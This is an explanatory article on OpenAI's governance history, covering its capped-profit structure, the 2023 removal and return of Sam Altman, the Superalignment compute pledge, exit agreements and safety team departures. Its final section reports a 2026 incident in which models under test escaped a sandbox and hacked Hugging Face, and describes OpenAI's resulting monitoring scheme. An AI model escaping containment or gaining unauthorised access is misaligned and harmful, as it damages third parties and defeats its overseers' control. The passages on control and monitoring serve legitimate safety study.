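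At 100 times the investment, $250 billion corresponds to $2.5 billion of capital. The total probably also covers employees, whose returns OpenAI capped too, and perhaps later investors. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not break the figure down. She discussed it with the events of 2019, but her order does not make clear whether it dates from then.

The $250 billion figure also gives some idea of what OpenAI meant in 2019 by "orders of magnitude more value". A hundred times $250 billion is $25 trillion, more than the American economy produced that year. OpenAI's public statement that the excess would go to the nonprofit was true, but without the $250 billion figure readers could not tell how remote that excess was. On its 2020 return, the nonprofit still described its goal as advancing AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

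### Karen Hao's investigation and other criticism

Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) accused OpenAI of switching sectors "willy-nilly" and was unimpressed by the limit on how many directors could have a financial interest. Its headline was wrong, because the nonprofit kept its status and its control. But the magazine was right that the switch changed more than OpenAI's legal form, since most of OpenAI's future work would now happen in the capped-profit company.

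In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop OpenAI from moving further from its original structure after changing it once, and how anyone could know that the 100-fold limit would not become 1,000-fold. He also wondered whether the minority of directors with stakes could use their wealth to take over the board's decisions. Nothing public could have reassured him about further changes, since OpenAI had reserved the right to update the structure. His worry about the limit proved roughly right, although OpenAI added annual growth to a later investor's cap instead of raising the original multiple.

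The most thorough criticism came from the journalist Karen Hao, who published an investigation of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review in February 2020. She visited the office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the organisation and other experts. According to Slashdot's summary, *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020), she found that fierce competitiveness and growing pressure for money had worn away the founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Employees described an organisation obsessed with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff.

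Hao also reported that OpenAI kept some projects secret, had employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them from talking to the press. Yet it tied their pay partly to how well they followed the Charter. The pay policy may have been a sincere attempt to make the mission matter in everyday work. It also gave managers financial leverage over people who interpreted the mission differently, which may help explain why staff talked so much about loyalty.

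Interviews are good evidence of what it was like to work at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that money caused the change. OpenAI's leaders had planned since 2016 to become less open, partly for safety reasons. Documents released in court make Hao's explanation more convincing. Seven months before her article appeared, OpenAI had accepted money from Microsoft and agreed to a contract that barred it from open-sourcing one of its models for a year.

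*OpenAI Under Fire* welcomed the prospect of a great return for OpenAI's employees and investors but objected to the company's secrecy. It called sharing knowledge crucial and warned that exaggerated claims could provoke a public backlash. Musk endorsed Hao's criticism and added that he did not trust OpenAI's leaders to develop safe AI.

### The case for outside capital

OpenAI's defence is that its mission needed more money than any charity could raise. The donation figures support this. Microsoft's first investment was seven and a half times the total donors gave OpenAI from 2016 onwards, and its three investments together were nearly 100 times that total. TechCrunch treated the 2019 announcement as essentially an admission that OpenAI was unlikely to raise enough as a nonprofit.

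TechCrunch added that a smaller budget would have mattered less if OpenAI had not been competing with companies like Google. The defence depends on this point, because OpenAI's need for billions came from its decision to build the most advanced systems itself. A nonprofit that studied safety, tested other companies' models or advised governments could have done useful work on $50 million a year. OpenAI had argued in the Charter that such work would not be enough, and anyone who accepts that argument will probably accept the need for investors too.

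But needing investors does not justify every term OpenAI gave them. It could have raised the same money while publishing the total cap, the transfer of its technology and the annual increase. Some investors might have preferred confidentiality, but it is hard to see why they would have objected to disclosing that the nonprofit's share began after $250 billion.

OpenAI raised a great deal of money under the capped structure but eventually found it too restrictive. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI complained that the structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests" of those financing the mission, and said it needed to raise capital on conventional terms. In 2019 OpenAI had presented the same feature as a virtue because it put the mission ahead of investors.

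### The 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit from control

OpenAI's leaders had private doubts about the structure well before that. In October 2020, notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives recorded a worry about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning", apparently referring to OpenAI. Microsoft did not legally own OpenAI, since the nonprofit controlled the company. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and most of its known outside capital, and a board that wanted to defy Microsoft would have had to find both elsewhere.

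In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI. He wanted to address the challenges of nonprofit control as OpenAI became "a more commercial effort". One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk".

A nonprofit that controls a business making its investors and staff rich could lose its tax exemption because of the private benefit to them. Altman was therefore responding to a real legal risk, which grew as OpenAI became more commercial. He could also have reduced that risk by lowering the caps or giving the nonprofit an earlier share of the profits. Removing the nonprofit from control would have protected its tax status, but the nonprofit would have lost the main thing it had received for its technology. Control was also the protection that OpenAI had emphasised most in 2019, when it published an extract from its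 paperwork to show that the nonprofit "retains control".

OpenAI did not carry out that part of the plan at the time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by January 2023 Microsoft was negotiating its third investment, of $10 billion. Axios' *How a Silicon Valley nonprofit became worth billions* (2023) predicted that much of the money would go straight to existing shareholders. Judge Gonzalez Rogers described the $10 billion as an investment in OpenAI Global, LLC, a new company that replaced OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors, and did not mention payments to shareholders.

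The new structure was more complicated, but the nonprofit still controlled all of it through OpenAI GP LLC. The nonprofit's directors could still decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI and dismiss the chief executive. TechRepublic describes a holding company that combined the interests of the nonprofit, employees and other investors and owned most of OpenAI Global, while Microsoft had a minority economic interest.

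## The board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's directors told Altman on a video call that they had dismissed him as chief executive. OpenAI had said since 2019 that the nonprofit controlled the company, but this is the only known time its board used that control against the people running the business. By the following Tuesday, the board had agreed to take him back.

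### A board of six

Early in 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left during the year and nobody replaced them. The remaining six were three insiders (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three independent directors (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University and had joined in late 2021. According to OpenAI (2023), the independent directors held no equity in the company.

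Four votes were enough to remove Altman because the board had six members; on a board of nine, they would not have been a majority. In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". The nonprofit's ability to discipline its chief executive therefore depended partly on which board seats were vacant.

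The three who left might not all have protected Altman. Zilis considered him a friend, but she testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that several incidents had made her worry about his candour (Local News Matters, 2026). One was a proposed deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company that had not yet shown it could produce power at scale. Altman and Brockman had a financial interest in Helion, but they disclosed it and did not vote, so this is better evidence that Zilis disliked the deal than that anyone hid something.

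### Five days in November

*Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), a New Yorker investigation, reports that Sutskever and the three independent directors secretly discussed for weeks that autumn whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run OpenAI. One of the three, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his complaints. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman, which he sent to them as a disappearing email, and also sent them a memo about Brockman. He kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

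On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reported that they were unanimous. In Friday's public statement they wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no examples. They also announced that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job, without mentioning that they had removed him from the board. Brockman resigned that day.

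The directors soon lost the support of the staff. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, moved to rehire Altman.

That weekend the directors also held their brief merger talks with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He did not know who had approached the other side first. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended.

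By Sunday evening the main question was who would sit on a new board. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a line-up, but that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work". At about 2.30 on Monday morning Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," she replied. The directors had decided to replace her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and had said in a statement that they stood by Altman's dismissal.

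Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal. Bret Taylor, who soon became the board's chair, later said that "over 95%" of employees had asked for Altman's return, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Shear also threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

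On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation. He formally returned on 29 November, when OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

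### The case against Altman

Toner gave her first long public explanation in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had obstructed the board by withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying" (Fortune, 2024). She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's start-up fund and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

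At the trial two years later, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said that Altman had repeatedly caused crises, and described a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. The two former directors' accounts agree, though both have an obvious interest in showing that they were right to dismiss him.

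Sutskever opened his memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Some of his evidence was poor. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He also wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. Nor had he checked her claim that Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. He said "it didn't occur to me". He suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but did not know whether anyone had talked to them. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

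Some of the evidence was firsthand, though. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, then a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati later testified that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. More than a year before the dismissal, she had written a list of complaints, which she apparently shared with Altman. She described constant panic and changing priorities, and objected to his view that "it didn't matter how we got to" a target of $100 million in revenue. The list is valuable evidence because she wrote it long before she had to explain her part in the crisis.

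Sutskever voted with Toner to remove Altman in November 2023, though he had at one point supported removing her from the board. In October, Toner had co-written a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Altman complained to her about it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director.

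He also had a strong financial reason to protect OpenAI. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he valued his stake at about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Although he now runs a competitor, his evidence against Altman is more persuasive than it would be if he had nothing to lose.

Altman denies the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, adding that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Bloomberg reported that when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether business associates had called him a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that." His denial concerns his intentions, and he could have left the directors without information they needed even if he meant no harm.

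### Candour and safety

Some of the complaints had little to do with safety. The start-up fund raised a question about Altman's financial interests, and Murati said her concerns were "completely management related".

Others involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed risky models before release. Toner testified that after GPT-4 came out, she learned that Microsoft had released a version without this body's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists GPT-4's deployment in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal. But a release by Microsoft would count against Altman only if he knew about it and did not tell the directors.

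The more direct accusation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model that OpenAI released in November 2023. Toner said the model had not gone through the Deployment Safety Board and that Altman told the directors it did not need to. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever's memo covered the same dispute, but he conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

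These witnesses complained that Altman misled people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety check, though none of them showed that the model was dangerous. Their complaint about candour bears directly on safety because part-time directors depend heavily on the chief executive to tell them what the company is doing. If he misreports the safety checks, they can't tell whether a release is harmless or reckless.

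David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, took a similar view at trial. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had lied about whether one was required. Schizer said a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depends on those assumptions, which the jury never ruled on.

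### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee an investigation, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, some of which favour the old board:

- The board had acted within its broad discretion to dismiss Altman.
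- Its public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- It had believed that removing him would ease management problems, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

Other findings favour Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted too quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving him a chance to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

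The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate" his removal does not show that the old board was wrong, because a board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive whom it is not obliged to dismiss. The summary also does not settle whether Altman lied. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had given their real reasons, but the summary does not address ChatGPT, the start-up fund or GPT-4 Turbo individually.

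OpenAI did not publish the full findings (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). It may have had good reasons, such as protecting witnesses. However, Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and Molo suggested to Altman at trial that his conditions for returning had included vetting the new directors with Nadella's approval. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the two men's independence. But without the evidence, outsiders have to take Taylor and Summers's word for conclusions that affected the chief executive they had agreed to work with.

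After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman regained his board seat less than four months after the settlement. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

### Why the dismissal failed

No court or regulator overturned the board's decision to remove Altman. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, and directors who held no equity had no money to lose by dismissing him. The structure worked as OpenAI had described it in 2019 until the board needed other people to accept its decision.

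The staff did not accept the dismissal, and they were free to resign. Many also had money at stake, because the dismissal threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. It is impossible to tell how much this influenced them, and wanting to sell shares would not rule out sincere concern for the company. In their letter, they objected to the way the board had acted and said it had undermined OpenAI's mission. Murati later said she backed Altman's return because the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

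Employees who resigned en masse would normally have needed months to find new investors, computers and legal rights to the technology. Microsoft could supply most of this immediately. It already ran OpenAI's computing. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), its agreements with OpenAI also gave it an exclusive licence to use and sell the technology, access to OpenAI's know-how and the right to place 20 Microsoft employees at OpenAI.

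The nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI's name, models and contracts, but it would have had almost nobody to develop the models and would have relied on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft's rights did not cover AGI, so in theory the directors could have limited what Microsoft took by declaring that GPT-4 was AGI, but few people would have believed them.

In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's claim that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Six years later the staff defeated the board in four days by threatening to leave, largely because they could take so much of the company's work with them.

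Nadella denied pressing the board to restore Altman, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. Murati's evidence partly supports him, since she said staff had organised the petition themselves. But Microsoft's job offer made their threat to leave credible, and Nadella was involved in the negotiations. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reported his acknowledgement that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and rejected at least two. He called their input suggestions, but these carried weight even without a formal veto because Microsoft could hire OpenAI's entire staff.

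According to Courthouse News, he acted because he wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

### Was the board's power real?

The nonprofit's control over OpenAI was limited, but people who call it an illusion go a little too far. The directors did remove Altman, and before giving in they secured D'Angelo's place on the board and Altman's agreement to an investigation. But they could not keep Altman out without the consent of the staff, and probably of Microsoft, and neither owed loyalty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

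Others think the board's power to remove Altman was sound but that the directors used it badly. There is plenty of evidence for this. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced", and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Nadella, who called the affair "amateur city", said the directors never explained to him what Altman had been less than candid about. On the first day, the directors could have given staff two or three documented examples of Altman's lack of candor. They apparently had such examples, since Toner gave several in 2024.

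The directors' worst mistake was probably to appoint Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend their decision. She had supplied much of the evidence, but according to Toner she never told her team so, and wanted the board to "legitimize" the dismissal before she would continue in the role. Toner thought Murati wanted to see which way the wind would blow but "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati and Sutskever had explained their complaints to the staff together on Friday afternoon, far fewer employees might have signed the letter.

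The board's secrecy is easier to defend. WilmerHale faulted the board for not warning stakeholders or hearing Altman's side, which would be fair criticism of most boards. But an open inquiry would have given Altman weeks to rally the staff and Microsoft. A better-prepared board could have kept the plan secret until it removed him on Friday and then explained itself fully, though it might still have lost.

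The third view is that Altman's return served the mission. During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The Charter supports her answer, extreme as it sounds, because the mission it sets out is for AGI to benefit humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it. A charity's directors should be willing to let its business fail if keeping it running would do more harm.

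Destroying OpenAI would have ended the nonprofit's control without stopping the research, because most of the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where Nadella was responsible to shareholders. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. He testified that he backed Altman's return to save the company and called it "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

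That is a good reason for the directors to have settled once the staff were ready to leave, but it does not show that the board was wrong about Altman. It would also justify reinstating any chief executive whom enough employees were willing to follow, however badly they had behaved as chief executive.

The reforms that followed mostly address how the board gets information. OpenAI created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which might have made Sutskever's disappearing emails unnecessary, and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Neither change made the nonprofit less dependent on its staff or on Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" under a board that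 was pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors.

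## Safety promises and practice since 2020

OpenAI's early safety promises, from Altman's "first-class requirement" of 2015 to the Charter, came with no budget or deadline. Some later promises were more specific. Several people who worked on safety explained why they left the company.

### The departures to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who worked on safety in OpenAI's early years and later became its vice-president of research, left in December 2020. His sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy, left too, as did Tom Brown, the lead engineer on GPT-3, and Jack Clark, the policy director. In May 2021 they and several former colleagues announced Anthropic, with $124 million from investors. Paul Christiano left separately to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Geoffrey Irving had already gone to DeepMind. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had written "AI Safety via Debate" at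 OpenAI, and all three left within three years of its publication.

In a friendly announcement, OpenAI said that Amodei's group was planning a project that would probably involve more research and less product development, and that the company supported the move. It did not mention any disagreement about safety.

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group that left with him believed models would keep improving with more computing power, but that making them bigger was not enough without work on alignment. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or over selling products, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said the disagreement was over how to do these things, and that he thought it more productive to pursue his own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's.

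He gave these explanations years later, as the head of a competitor that markets itself on safety. He had also led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he was no more opposed to building powerful models than the people he left behind. The departures show that several of OpenAI's most senior safety people thought they could do the work better elsewhere. That is a serious judgement, but it does not prove that OpenAI had abandoned safety. In January 2021, OpenAI hired Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, from DeepMind to lead its alignment work.

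### What the Superalignment pledge covered

Leike and Sutskever made OpenAI's most measurable safety promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling an AI much smarter than people. They wrote that nobody knew how to do this. Existing techniques, such as training on human preferences, depend on people being able to judge what the AI does.

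The team planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then use huge amounts of computing power to multiply its work. To trust this AI researcher, they would first need ways to train it on tasks that people could not easily check, using other AIs to help evaluate the results. They would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected them.

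OpenAI promised its Superalignment effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The 20% applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

The timing was also unclear. A person familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) lists three possible readings. The table shows how much computing the effort would have received under each, as a percentage of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

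| Reading | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1–2% | 1–2% | 1–2% | 14–17% |

The announcement also left unclear who would get the computing. OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so the new team was not necessarily entitled to all of it. The computing was still meant for that problem, and OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer.

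### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" capacity. These sources said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was involved in the decisions.

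Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. He remained an employee but never returned to work. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the crisis does little to excuse it.

The team did produce research. In December 2023 it published an experiment on how people might supervise an AI smarter than themselves. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, often wrongly, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, performing between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but below its own full ability. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers that month. But one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

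Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years, reassigning the remaining 25 or so members. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security and monitoring. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, but he had criticised OpenAI publicly while its exit terms still allowed it to penalise him for it.

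Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep "elevating" its safety work. But they disagreed with him about method, putting more weight on rigorous testing of each new model than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. In April 2026, Altman was still defending the practice of releasing models gradually and learning from how people use them, calling it one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out. The Superalignment team, however, was supposed to prepare for systems whose failures a company might not get a chance to correct.

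OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It could argue that other teams' alignment work counted towards the 20%, or that it meant to provide most of the computing later, since the four years do not end until July 2027. Neither argument is very convincing. OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet", so other teams would have had to do an enormous amount of alignment work to make up the difference. And if OpenAI had intended to provide the computing later, it would have had little reason to disband the team that was going to use it.

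In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that, as OpenAI had said in July 2023, it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing to "safety efforts across the entire company". This misstated the original pledge, under which product safety work was additional. The new version could include that work, so it is much easier to satisfy. OpenAI could show whether it had kept either version by publishing how much computing it used and for what. On the available evidence, it broke the 2023 pledge in substance while the team existed.

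### Exit agreements

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing shares in OpenAI that they had already earned. This fear was reasonable, because the company's exit agreements required departing employees to promise never to criticise OpenAI or acknowledge the promise itself. If they broke it, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, and it told them they would also lose it if they refused to sign.

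The news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024, the week OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leaders, had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

Altman replied that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by him, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. This does not prove that he lied, since chief executives do sign long documents without reading every clause, but he was at least careless about his company's threat to people's savings.

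On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise it, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. OpenAI retreated quickly and fairly completely, but only after the press had found out.

The agreements made OpenAI's other safety promises harder to check, though they did not break a specific pledge, since OpenAI had never publicly promised that former staff could speak freely. Outsiders learned mainly from former staff what the Superalignment team had received, and those former staff had a financial reason to keep quiet. For the same reason, the shortage of public complaints from people who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

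### The mission in the tax returns

Every year the nonprofit describes its mission on its tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the wording for 2016 to 2024 and noted that the IRS can use these descriptions to judge whether a charity is sticking to its purpose.

| Tax year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly |
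| 2018 | It drops the sentence about sharing its plans |
| 2020 | It shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | It now aims to develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI itself |
| 2022 | It adds "safely", so that its AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | It replaces the whole statement with "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI's 2024 tax return became public in November 2025, just after the company restructured. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the mission statement no longer included the word "safely". He connected the change with OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profits. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes his argument that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission did not mention it.

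Gioino's article overstated the change in two ways. She counted six revisions, but her own list shows five. She also wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier return, but OpenAI used the word only in those for 2022 and 2023. Every return before 2024 did mention "safe" AI somewhere, though. The new statement also left out two other early promises, to spread AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", the second of which had been hard to believe since 2019.

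Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "rephrased" its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits, and that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". Earlier documents partly support this. The short version is the mission in the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI had put nearly the same words into its certificate of incorporation in April 2020. In the 2024 return, OpenAI therefore brought its tax form into line with a legal purpose it had adopted four years earlier.

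The deletion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities suddenly changed in 2024. Ebrahim's point about accountability is still partly right. The mission still implies safety, since an AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, but a board can more easily compromise on safety when the mission only implies it. The explicit safety duties that OpenAI accepted in 2025 came from its agreements with the attorneys general.

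### Safety teams after Superalignment

OpenAI dissolved other teams too. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left, and OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that in February 2026 OpenAI broke up a team whose job was to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI gave the members other work and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist".

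Achiam had also left by August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed three other recent departures: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year.

A company may have good reasons to break up a safety team, since researchers who sit with the people training a model can sometimes influence the model more than a separate group can. OpenAI also never promised to keep any particular team. But spreading safety staff across the company makes it even harder for outsiders to tell how many people and how much computing power safety work gets.

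### The Hugging Face breach and the first pause

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models when they escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

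Hugging Face had announced five days earlier that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. AI executives pressed OpenAI for more details, according to Fortune (2026), and Brockman avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report when it finished its review.

The breach exposed a weakness in OpenAI's reliance on gradual release, because the harm came from models the company was still testing internally. OpenAI's main safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, date from 2023 and require stronger safeguards as models reach more dangerous levels of ability. In a 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe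 harm.

After the breach, OpenAI tightened its rules. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also admitted its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models could use tools.

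The new monitoring starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity.

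The 2023 pledge was for research on controlling future systems, so it doesn't cover the roughly 20% of extra computing that this monitoring needs, although some of that computing might count towards Altman's looser version of the pledge. The monitoring does show that OpenAI is spending heavily on security and monitoring, which Leike said two years earlier it was neglecting.

These rules are unusually specific. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check whether every relevant run was monitored and whether staff stopped suspicious activity in time. The public doesn't have that access, so outsiders' confidence in the rules depends on whom OpenAI allows to see the records.

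Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stressed that the pause was limited, since most research and product work continued. It also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who doubted that one laboratory could slow down for long, because doing so "worsens your positioning in the race". OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, and cited its new safety and security requirements.

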